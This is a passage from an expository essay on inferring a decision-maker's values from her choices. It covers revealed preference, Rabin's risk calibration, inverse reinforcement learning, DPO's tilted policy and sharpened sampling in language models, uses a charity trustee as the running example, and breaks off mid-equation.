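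For the trustee's first three years, the analyst can set every $\lambda_t$ to 1 and the $u_t$ to 10, 20 and 30. All the inequalities then hold with equality, and all three terms in the formula reduce to $x + y$. Other numbers would give a different function, but because prices were the same every year, it would still depend only on $x + y$ and rank all bundles in the same order. Afriat's construction therefore represents the trustee as caring about the total number of children helped and being indifferent between healing a child and teaching one.

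### Three functions for one record

The trustee may be nothing like that. At least two other familiar functions rationalise the same three choices:

| Function | What she would care about | Choice at prices (1, 1), budget 20 | Choice at prices (1, 4), budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln x + \ln y$ | proportional gains in each cause | (10, 10) | (20, 5) |
| $\min(x, y)$ | whichever cause has less | (10, 10) | (8, 8) |
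| $x + y$ | total children helped | (10, 10), tied with every other full split | (40, 0) |

The choices in the last column maximise each function within the budget $x + 4y = 40$. Under $\ln x + \ln y$, one more unit of money adds $1/x$ if she spends it on the clinic and $1/(4y)$ if she spends it on literacy. These are equal at the best bundle, so $x = 4y$, and the budget gives $(20, 5)$. Under $\min(x, y)$, any excess of one kind of work adds nothing, so $x = y$, and $5x = 40$ gives $(8, 8)$. Under $x + y$, money helps four times as many children when spent on the clinic as when spent on literacy, so she spends all 40 on the clinic.

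One of these trustees spends equal money on the two causes, another buys equal amounts of work, and the third helps as many children as she can. When both prices are 1, an even split is consistent with all three aims. At the new prices, their bundles help 2,500, 1,600 and 4,000 children respectively. The best bundle by one function can be terrible by another. The third trustee's bundle, $(40, 0)$, closes the literacy programme, so $\min(x, y)$ takes its lowest possible value and $\ln x + \ln y$ falls to minus infinity.

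Ruling out functions that fit only through ties does not remove the problem. It would exclude $x + y$, and there is a reason to do so, since a trustee who was really indifferent would be unlikely to split the money evenly three times running. But the function $x + y + 0.01 \min(x, y)$ has an even split as its unique best choice whenever the prices are equal, and at prices $(1, 4)$ its best choice is still $(40, 0)$.

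Even infinitely many more years at equal prices would not help the analyst choose between the trustee's three functions, because all three fit even splits. Dziewulski and colleagues report a 2015 result by Philip Reny that GARP still guarantees a utility function when the record is infinite. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) extends this to certain budgets with non-linear prices, but neither result makes the function unique.

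A small difference in price is enough to test $x + y$. If literacy work costs 1 per cent more than clinic work and the budget is 10, a trustee who maximises $x + y$ buys $(10, 0)$. Maximising the other two functions gives about $(5, 4.95)$ and $(4.98, 4.98)$, which are too close to tell apart in real accounts. The analyst needs a large price difference to separate those two, and a single purchase at prices of 1 for clinic work and 4 for literacy work would separate all three. The analyst could also ask the trustee to choose between two allocations. Only $\min(x, y)$ ranks $(8, 8)$ above $(20, 5)$, and only $x + y$ ranks $(40, 0)$ above $(20, 5)$.

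### Bounds on choices at new prices

Infinitely many functions besides these three fit the record. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to forecast purchases without picking a formula. Given new prices and a new budget, the analyst finds every bundle the trustee could buy without violating GARP when that purchase is added to her record. By Afriat's theorem, these are exactly the bundles that are a best choice for some increasing, concave function that fits the record.

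At prices $(1, 4)$ and a budget of 40, she can afford $(5, 5)$, which costs 25, but not $(10, 10)$, which costs 50. A new purchase can therefore violate GARP only if she could also have bought it in the first year, when she had 10 to spend. If she spends the full 40, the only such bundle is $(0, 10)$, which gives everything to the more expensive cause. Three years of a wise trustee's choices therefore rule out only that split.

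Suppose she buys $(20, 5)$ in the fourth year. The analyst adds this to the record and predicts her choice at prices $(1, 2)$ with a budget of 30. Both $(20, 5)$ and $(10, 10)$ would cost 30, so whatever she buys is revealed preferred to both. Buying $(24, 3)$ would contradict her choice in the fourth year, when she spent 40 on $(20, 5)$ although $(24, 3)$ would have cost 36. Buying $(6, 12)$ would contradict her choice in the second year, when she spent 20 on $(10, 10)$ although $(6, 12)$ would have cost 18. The same comparisons leave only bundles with 10 to 20 units of clinic work. Without the fourth year, the range would have been 10 to 30.

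The new purchase helps only when prices move in one direction. If clinic work becomes the expensive cause, at prices $(4, 1)$ and a budget of 40, the bounds again rule out just one bundle, $(10, 0)$. In this example, the bounds are fairly tight at prices between those the trustee has faced but rule out almost nothing at prices beyond them.

Tightening the bounds requires a further assumption. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that if no chain of purchases reveals bundle A to be at least as good as bundle B, there is always a preference that fits the record and ranks A strictly below B. *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models* (2019) gives similar bounds on the distribution of choices at the new prices when choices vary at random.

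### From small bets to large ones

The analyst can get sharper predictions by assuming a form for the function. For risky choices, economists commonly assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that utility depends on total wealth. Under that assumption, a record of small bets determines what the agent would do with large ones, but the predicted choices are absurd.

Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved a theorem about people who maximise expected utility and whose utility function is increasing and concave in wealth. If such a person would refuse, at every level of wealth, a coin toss on which she would lose \$100 or gain \$110, she must also refuse to risk \$1,000 on a coin toss, however much she could win.

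The proof turns on how fast money must lose its value to her. Let $r$ be the utility of her last \$100, which is what she would lose on the bet. Since she refuses, the next \$110 is worth at most $r$. Now imagine her \$110 richer. She still refuses, so the following \$110 is worth at most as much as the \$100 just below it. By concavity, that \$100, the upper part of the \$110 she has just gained, is worth at most 10/11 of the whole, or $\tfrac{10}{11} r$. Each further block of \$110 is likewise worth at most 10/11 of the one before, so no gain can be worth more than

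$$r\left(1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots\right) = 11r.$$

Losses grow in the other direction. The first two losses of \$100 cost her at least $r$ each, the next two at least $1.1r$ each, the next two at least $1.21r$, and so on. Ten of them cost at least

$$2r\,(1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + 1.1^3 + 1.1^4) \approx 12.2r.$$

A loss of \$1,000 therefore outweighs any gain. A companion chapter, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000), uses stakes a tenth as large to show how fast the value of an extra dollar falls. Someone who always refuses a 50-50 bet to lose \$10 or gain \$11 values the 880th dollar above her present wealth at most 1/2,000 as much as a dollar she already has.

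The argument holds in any currency and at any scale. Suppose the trustee turns down an even chance of losing £10,000 or gaining £11,000 for her charities, whatever the size of the fund. A machine that maximises the analyst's function will then turn down any even chance of losing £100,000, which is 1 per cent of one year's money, however large the possible gain, even if winning would build a hospital in every town in the country.

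No finite record could establish that she refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, yet the proof needs this premise to step from one block of money to the next. Rabin shows that a weaker premise still leads to strange results. Someone who turns down a 50-50 bet to lose \$100 or gain \$105 whenever she has less than \$350,000 must, at a wealth of \$340,000, turn down a 50-50 bet to lose \$4,000 or gain \$635,670. This weaker premise still requires her to refuse the small bet over a very wide range of wealth.

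Another reply rejects the assumption that utility depends on total wealth. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't specify what the outcomes are. If they are gains and losses relative to her current wealth, refusing the bet when rich and refusing it when poor reflect the same fact about one function, and the argument's steps no longer connect. But her choice between two final sums may then depend on how much she started with, which a wise trustee may not want a machine to copy.

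Rabin blames expected utility. He thinks most refusals of modest bets are explained by *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss from the status quo more heavily than an equal gain. He adds that people tend to judge bets one at a time. Suppose someone refuses a coin toss that would either lose her \$100 or gain her \$200. If she would refuse it at all nearby levels of wealth, expected utility implies that she should also refuse a hundred such tosses together, although they would gain her \$5,000 on average, with a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. Almost everyone would accept the hundred tosses. Similarly, a trustee who declines risky pilot projects one by one might gladly approve a hundred of them at once, but a machine that fitted her refusals with expected utility over wealth would reject the whole set.

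Dropping expected utility does not automatically solve the problem. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to general alternatives. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) finds a tension between three requirements that any theory might be expected to meet: the agent dislikes small gambles, always prefers a gamble with better chances of exceeding every sum, and takes account of the other risks she already bears. Other theories do better, at least in examples. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) gives a model in which the agent refuses an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10 but accepts scaled-up versions of it. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) proves results like Rabin's for people whose choices are partly random, and finds that predictions from small stakes are again counterintuitive.

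Expected utility over wealth therefore leaves the analyst far less freedom than GARP did, so it can commit the machine to large choices that the trustee would reject at once. The analyst would see no sign of this in her record of small bets, because the function fits every one of them.

### Values and mistakes

Until now the analyst has assumed that each recorded choice was the best one by the trustee's own values. But wise people make mistakes. The analyst sees only that the trustee keeps rejecting foreign projects. She may value them as much as any others but misread budgets in a foreign currency, or she may read the budgets correctly and prefer to spend the money at home. A machine meant to correct her mistakes would fund the foreign projects in the first case and reject them in the second.

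*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from her skill and biases. It describes her by a *reward function* $R$, which scores actions in situations by what she values, and a *planner* $p$, which contains all her skill and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows her policy $\pi$ in every situation still knows only that $p(R) = \pi$. For any $R$, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$.

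Several of the solutions that fit the trustee's behaviour exactly are silly. She might value nothing and act from blind habit. She might value doing exactly what she does in each situation, for its own sake, and do it perfectly. Or she might want to avoid everything she does, yet always pick the option that is worst by her own values. Any sensible pair $(p, R)$ that fits exactly also has an opposite that does, in which she values the reverse of $R$ and her planner reliably pursues the reverse of what she values.

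If the machine keeps the planner together with the reward function, it behaves as she does under every one of these pairs and passes the fidelity test. But if, to get rid of her mistakes, the analyst discards the planner and has the machine maximise $R$ alone, the machine's behaviour depends on the pair. Under the first silly pair it may do anything, under the second it copies her mistakes, and under the third it does anything except what she would do. Since any reward function is possible, Armstrong and Mindermann can apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards, which shows that whatever policy the machine follows, there is a reward function for which it falls short of the best achievable value by at least half the worst shortfall any policy could have.

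Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists routinely do, doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A short program can compute her policy from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines can then build each of the three silly pairs from that policy, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The opposite of a sensible pair differs from it by only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what she values from its reverse.

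How far this defeats the reply depends on whether the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the silly ones, which they only conjecture. Their evidence is suggestive. A full account of human bias would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky put the Allais gambles to people in 1974, the participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. However, the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and the sensible pair would be the shortest in a sufficiently contrived one. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity does not favour a sensible pair over its opposite.

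I find the theorem convincing as a warning about the assumptions an analyst brings to the record, but it gives no reason to think the trustee's values are unknowable. People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They think a few of these *normative assumptions*, with enough data, might be sufficient to work out a person's values. The trustee's colleagues, for example, would assume that she does not hate foreigners and that anyone can misread an exchange rate. Asking her would also help, but only if the analyst assumes that she understands her own mistakes. People's reports of their values also change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

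### Watching her in more than one environment

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. An environment consists of situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. Researchers hope that a reward function learned in one environment will produce good choices in others.

Observing the trustee in one environment is not enough to identify her utility function, even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose she can fund either a new school, which has an even chance of opening, or a summer course, which is sure to run. Two candidate functions both give the course 0.7 points. The first gives 1 point if the school opens, while the second gives 0.5 points for making the school grant, whether or not the school opens. The grant is worth 0.5 under both functions, so she would choose the course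 under either. If a better builder then raises the school's chance of opening to 0.9, the grant is worth 0.9 under the first function but still 0.5 under the second. She would now fund the school under the first function and the course under the second, so the analyst needs to see what she does after the builder arrives to tell the functions apart.

This pattern is general. At any finite inverse temperature, an expert's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives every action $a$ in situation $s$ some probability. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a formula for every reward function that would produce a given policy in one environment. With time indices left out, it is

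$$r(s, a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ discounts the future, and $\nu$ attaches a number to each situation. The analyst may choose $\nu$ freely. Changing it adds a bonus at one point and takes the expected amount back at another, as when the point for an open school moves to the grant. This is *potential shaping*, and it leaves her best behaviour unchanged as long as the probabilities stay the same. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the only other freedom is to change the reward on paths she has no chance of taking.

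A second environment with different probabilities removes some of the freedom, because a bonus that cancels out in one environment no longer cancels in the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2022 proof that a reward function learned across environments with linearly independent transition probabilities transfers to new environments, even if the analyst cannot identify it completely. Linear independence here means roughly that no environment is a blend of the others. The choice of environments can matter more than the amount of data from each. In an example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a reward learned in one environment also works in another, but one learned in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback.

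*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environments in which it watches the expert. Two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity about the reward, and the paper asks how to choose among those available when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Its method first watches the expert in every available environment to estimate the reward roughly. It then returns to whichever environment would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Demonstrations in an environment can't reveal parts of the reward that don't affect the expert's behaviour there, however many the learner collects. After $n$ rounds, the loss of true value in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly as $1/n$, but some error may remain permanently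 in other environments. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with to learn an equally transferable reward.

Instead of waiting for sixty more real decisions, the analyst could write sixty hypothetical files for the trustee to decide. In some files, a flood has closed the clinic, or teachers cost four times as much. Her answers would distinguish between many utility functions that fit her twelve years of decisions in one district equally well, provided she chooses on paper as she would with real money.

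Different assumptions about mistakes explain why these results seem to contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who say that watching an agent in more environments need not help. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal apart from random variation, that the learner knows her inverse temperature, and that her reward is a weighted sum of known features. These assumptions in effect fix the planner, which lets new environments narrow down the reward. If the expert falls short of the assumed standard, the guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall. If the trustee misreads foreign budgets in every environment, more demonstrations will not remove that error.

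In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) learn from several imperfect demonstrators instead of one perfect expert. Someone declares how far each demonstrator falls short of the best. The learner rules out every reward function under which any demonstrator's shortfall would be larger than declared, and keeps the rest. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set, and Kim and colleagues work out exactly when it shrinks. They can also bound the error when none of the demonstrators is close to optimal, as long as together they cover enough of the possible behaviour. The analyst could learn more from three trustees of three charities than from one, but he would still have to declare how good each of them is, which he cannot infer from their choices.

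## Turning the likelihood of wise behaviour into a utility and sharpening it

Even a trustee who makes no mistakes may choose differently from one day to the next, as when she picked the new ward over the literacy centre in seven of ten nearly identical decisions. The analyst can represent such choices by estimating how likely she is to pick each option and turning those probabilities into scores.

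### Two utilities for the same odds

Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that she picks option $a$, and let the option's score be $u(a) = \ln \pi(a)$. A machine that picks options with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}$ is then picking them in proportion to $\pi(a)^\beta$. When the inverse temperature $\beta$ is 1, it picks the ward seven times in ten, as she does. An option she never picks scores minus infinity.

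*Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* leads to the same utility. It assumes the expert maximises her reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how evenly she spreads her choices. The learner looks for the reward that makes her recorded choices most probable, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. For a one-off decision, if the bonus has a weight of one and the reward can take any form, that reward is $\ln \pi(a)$ plus a constant.

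The entropy bonus favours an even spread over all the options, including absurd ones. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also considers a penalty on KL divergence from a reference policy $Q$, which keeps behaviour close to $Q$ instead. With this penalty, a machine chooses the policy $P$ that maximises

$$\sum_a P(a)\, r(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q).$$

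The best choice is the *tilted policy*

$$P_\beta(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, Q(a)\, e^{\beta r(a)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, solve the formula for $r(a)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_\beta)\right]$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $P$, the machine does best when the divergence is zero, and that happens only if $P = P_\beta$.

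At $\beta = 0$ the machine behaves like the reference policy. Each unit increase in $\beta$ multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by $e^{r(a) - r(b)}$, and in the limit the machine picks only the options with the highest reward among those to which $Q$ gives nonzero probability. The average reward never falls as $\beta$ increases, because its derivative with respect to $\beta$ is the variance of the reward under the current policy. But if $r$ is a proxy, the true value can fall while the average of $r$ rises.

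Solving for the reward also shows that any policy $P$ is the tilted policy for the reward $\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) relies on this to train language models on pairs of outputs in which people have marked the better one. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), DPO fits a policy of the tilted form directly. It needs no separate reward model, because the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference serves as the reward.

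The analyst can therefore use either utility to describe the trustee's choice of the ward seven times in ten. Suppose the analyst uses other trustees in the county as the reference for the log-ratio, and they pick the ward nine times in ten when offered the same choice. The table gives the share of decisions in which the machine picks the ward.

| Utility | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta \to \infty$ |
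|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln \pi(a)$, starting from an even split | 70% | 84% | 98.6% | 100% |
| $\ln \frac{\pi(a)}{Q(a)}$, starting from the other trustees | 70% | 38% | 1% | 0% |

Both utilities fit her choices perfectly at $\beta = 1$, but they lead to opposite policies in the limit. Maximising log-probability exaggerates what she usually does, while maximising the log-ratio exaggerates what sets her apart from her peers. She funds literacy centres three times as often as they do, so with the log-ratio the machine ends up funding nothing else. That result is defensible if we assume she shares her peers' bias towards wards and has overcome only part of it, but her choices fit equally well with the view that seven in ten is right.

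Log-probability also depends on how finely the analyst describes the options. If three builders bid for the ward and she picks each equally often, each version of the ward has a probability of about 23 per cent, and the literacy centre, at 30 per cent, becomes the most likely option. The log-ratio stays the same as long as the other trustees, when they choose the ward, also pick each builder equally often.

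### The likeliest hundred decisions

Now suppose the trustee decides 100 independent cases, with a 70 per cent chance of making her usual choice in each. Her record shows 70 usual choices and 30 exceptions. The single likeliest sequence of decisions is the usual choice every time, with probability

$$0.7^{100} \approx 3 \times 10^{-16}.$$

This sequence is the most likely one, but it contains none of her exceptions, and she would almost certainly never produce it. Any particular sequence with 30 exceptions is about 110 billion times less likely, but there are about $3 \times 10^{25}$ of those, and together they have a probability of nearly 9 per cent. She makes between 20 and 40 exceptions about 98 per cent of the time.

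Moderate sharpening has the same effect, but weaker. At an inverse temperature of 4, the machine makes an exception in about three cases out of a hundred.

Removing nearly all of the exceptions may be an improvement if they were slips, such as budgets she misread on thirty different occasions. But they may have been the thirty cases in which she found out, on a visit, that the new ward would have no nurses. In that case, the machine's choices no longer reflect the knowledge of particular cases that made her judgment worth copying.

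The analyst can restore exceptions like these by giving the machine the facts behind them. If every file states whether nurses are available, he can estimate her probabilities separately for files with and without nurses. She almost always funds the ward when nurses are available and the centre when they aren't, so the likeliest sequence now has all 30 exceptions in the right places.

A partial clue restores the exceptions less accurately. Suppose she made an exception in 25 of the 40 cases where the clinic's director had recently left and in 5 of the other 60, and the files show only whether the director had left. The most likely sequence has an exception in all 40 cases. The machine now matches her choice in 80 cases instead of 70, but it makes ten more exceptions than she did. With two options, the machine makes an exception only when one is more than 50 per cent likely, so a clue that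 raises the probability from 30 to 45 per cent does not change its choice.

Some exceptions don't depend on the facts of the case. If she is giving each cause its turn, her decisions are not independent, and the machine needs a record of what she funded recently. After three wards in a row, the centre may be the most likely next choice. If she draws lots because both causes have a fair claim, nothing in the files predicts the draw, and a machine must also draw lots to treat the causes as she does.

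### Empty translations and repeated sentences

Machine translation provided an early example of what happens when a program finds the single most probable output. Translation systems learn from human translations how probable each possible translation is, and they write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. There are too many possible translations to check one by one, so engineers normally use *beam search*, which keeps only a few of the most probable partial translations at each step. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a way to search exactly. Adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so the program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

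Stahlberg and Byrne compared beam search with exact search on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. Beam search with ten partial translations scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Exact search scored 2.1, because the most likely translation under the model was empty for 51.8 per cent of the sentences. Beam search failed to find the most likely translation for 57.7 per cent of the sentences, and its good results depended on those failures. When Stahlberg and Byrne required exact search to match the length of the human translation, it scored slightly higher than beam search, 37.9 to 37.0, on the roughly half of the sentences for which this was feasible.

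Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found a similar problem when they used the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from web pages. Beam search, which looks for high-probability text, produced bland writing that repeated the same sentences, and each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. GPT-2 assigned much lower probability to human writing than to this text. Yet sampling from the model without any sharpening gave incoherent text, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens had substantial probability in total. Holtzman and colleagues got better results by sampling at each step only from the most likely tokens that together held most of the probability.

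Later work attributed much of the problem to the number of acceptable outputs. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the most likely translation has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary, while the distribution as a whole reproduces many statistics of human translations well. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, used the same kind of network for translation and for grammar correction, where few answers are acceptable. Wider beam search made the translations worse but did not harm the corrections, and the most likely correction had about 40 per cent of the probability on average.

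Even a perfect model's most likely output can be terrible. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and training data in which one of ten bad texts occasionally replaces a good one. A bad text is the most likely output if replacements make up more than about 8 in $10^{30}$ of the data. Something similar could happen to the trustee. Suppose that in 2 per cent of decisions she is ill and her office repeats last year's split, while in the rest she chooses about equally often among a hundred careful divisions. Each careful division has a probability of about 0.98 per cent, so the most likely decision is to repeat last year's split.

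Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most likely outputs of LLaMA-7B, a larger and newer language model, on 1,000 prompts. The most likely output was empty for 70.7 per cent of them, and most of the rest were factual questions with one answer. For two versions of the model trained further to follow instructions, it was empty for 16 and 7.7 per cent of prompts. Setting the output length in advance mostly solved the problem in smaller models for translation and story-writing, at least on the short outputs that the researchers could search. A similar constraint would not help with the trustee's hundred cases, because if the analyst requires exactly 30 exceptions, every way of placing them is equally likely.

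Newer systems still have trouble at low temperatures. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), models that write out long chains of reasoning tend to repeat themselves when they always choose the most likely next token. Adding randomness reduces the looping but doesn't correct the learning errors that cause it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for such models, or inverse temperatures between about 1.7 and 1.

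### Sharpening that improves answers

Searching for the most likely output can also remove errors. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a writer who misspells each word with a probability of one in ten. This writer's hundred-word stories have ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none, but the most likely story has no misspellings.

Chess players' mistakes may work in the same way. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human games and found that it could sometimes play better than any player in the data. They also proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible. If players tend to agree on a good move but blunder in different ways, the most likely move is better than what most of them would play.

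The strongest results for sharpening come from Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They asked whether a language model could reason better, without further training, if its likelier answers were sampled more often. They sampled whole answers from the *power distribution*, in which an answer $x$ has probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is its probability under the original model. This is equivalent to using log-probability as the utility and $\alpha$ as the inverse temperature. They set $\alpha$ to 4.

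Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten revisions after each block. For each revision, it picks a random earlier point, rewrites the text from there, and uses a rule that favours more probable text to decide whether to keep the new version. With unlimited revisions, the answers would follow the power distribution. With ten per block, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

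Karan and Du compared this with lowering the temperature at each token and with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, which had trained the model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. These are their scores for the model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Original model | Low temperature | Power distribution | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
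| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 7.05 | 5.29 | 8.59 | 7.62 |

Sharpening achieved most of the gain from reinforcement learning in mathematics and a larger gain in programming, without a reward or anyone to check the answers. It also kept the answers more varied than reinforcement learning did. In mathematics, the chance that at least one of several attempts was right was at least as high as the original model's. Karan and Du got the best results with an intermediate $\alpha$ of 4, so more sharpening was not always better, although accuracy changed little once $\alpha$ was above 2.

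Sharpening whole answers can favour a different choice from sharpening one token at a time. Suppose the trustee funds the ward 40 per cent of the time and each of three literacy projects 20 per cent of the time, and the machine sharpens with an exponent of 2. If it chooses a cause first, it compares $0.4^2$ with $0.6^2$ and picks literacy 69 per cent of the time. If it chooses among complete decisions, it compares $0.4^2$ with three times $0.2^2$ and picks the ward 57 per cent of the time. Karan and Du suggest that sharpening whole answers suits reasoning because it avoids steps that look promising but lead only to improbable conclusions.

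Others have made the method faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports cutting the time per answer more than tenfold while keeping the improvement in reasoning. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model to give sharpened answers in a single attempt, which raised accuracy by up to 23.0 points on MATH500.

### One right answer and several good ones

*Sharpen Without Search* offers an explanation for these gains. A model may give the right answer more probability than any one wrong answer and still usually be wrong, because there are many wrong answers. If the right answer has a probability of 30 per cent and seven wrong ones have 10 per cent each, raising the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalising them makes the model right 92 per cent of the time. The same exponent lowers accuracy if the errors are concentrated on one answer that is more likely than the right one. If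 one wrong answer has 40 per cent and three others have 10 per cent each, the right answer falls from 30 to 24 per cent.

Even in mathematics, it is doubtful that the power distribution itself produces the gains. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing programs come nowhere near sampling from it with realistic amounts of computation. Much of the benefit came from generating several candidates and keeping the most probable. To get closer to the power distribution, they trained models to target it directly, using log-probability as the reward. If the reward is $\ln Q(a)$, the tilted policy is proportional to $Q(a)^{1+\beta}$, so this training also sharpens the distribution.

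The results depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, improved from 73.1 to 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and from 35.9 to 41.0 on GPQA. The version without that training gave answers that were far too short. Talwar and colleagues explain that shorter answers have a higher total probability, and that methods that use less computation avoid the problem because they miss their target. Stahlberg and Byrne had reached much the same conclusion about beam search seven years earlier.

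Sharpening also helps less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated Karan and Du's method on three other models. It added between 2 and 4 points on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. For one model, the share of AIME attempts without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent. Reinforcement learning had improved the same model much more. Zhang and colleagues recovered about 90 per cent of that improvement by using the trained model only for the roughly 4 per cent of tokens where the two models' likeliest choices differed, and the original model for the rest. Most of the improvement therefore came from a few choices that the original model did not rank first, and sharpening makes such choices rarer.

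Sharpening can make correct answers more common and still produce worse decisions. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, studied a common method in which a model answers a question several times and the most frequent answer is chosen. Sharpening with an exponent of 4 worsened results in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. One cause is that several lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Suppose three arguments for the literacy centre each have a probability of 15 per cent, and one argument for the ward has 25 per cent. The centre is ahead by 45 to 25, but after the same sharpening, the argument for the ward is more than twice as probable as the three for the centre combined. Yang and colleagues also show that the same exponent can barely change the answers to one question and nearly eliminate the variety in the answers to another,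 depending on how widely the log-probabilities spread.

This matters more for judgment than for mathematics. A mathematics problem has a right answer regardless of the model's habits, so anyone can check whether sharpening has brought the model closer to it. The trustee may have several good options and a reason to vary between them, and there is no answer key to check those choices against. The benefit can extend beyond problems with one answer. On AlpacaEval, which tests general requests, Karan and Du's method beat the original model for all three models they tested. But another language model judged the results by comparing single responses, which cannot show whether sensible variety has disappeared. These studies also mostly used models with no more than eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

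Training on people's preferences can unintentionally have the same effect as sharpening. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that people who rate responses tend to favour the more typical one even when both are equally correct, so part of the reward is effectively log-probability. It also finds that trained models do not always lose variety and can have too much of it.

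The tilted policy leaves the odds between equally rewarded options unchanged, but actual training can reduce variety even when every good option earns the same reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) explains that when a model learns from its own attempts, the kinds of correct solution it already produces most often get the most reinforcement. They become more common still, and rare kinds eventually stop appearing. A machine trained to fund either the ward or the centre, with the same reward for both, could end up funding only wards.

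Sharpening removes the trustee's mistakes only where she makes them less often than the right choice. If she misreads foreign budgets 70 per cent of the time, an inverse temperature of 4 raises that to 97 per cent. Before sharpening anything, the analyst could give her the thirty exceptional files again, with the names changed so that she does not recognise them. If facts in the files explain her exceptions, she should repeat nearly all of them. If the exceptions were due to chance, she should repeat about nine. In that case, he would still have to ask her whether the other twenty-one were slips or her way of sharing the money fairly, because her choices would look the same either way.

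## Why stronger search favours the function's errors

Any function the analyst fits to the trustee's record will misjudge some options. Write the score of option $a$ as

$$u(a) = v(a) + \varepsilon(a),$$

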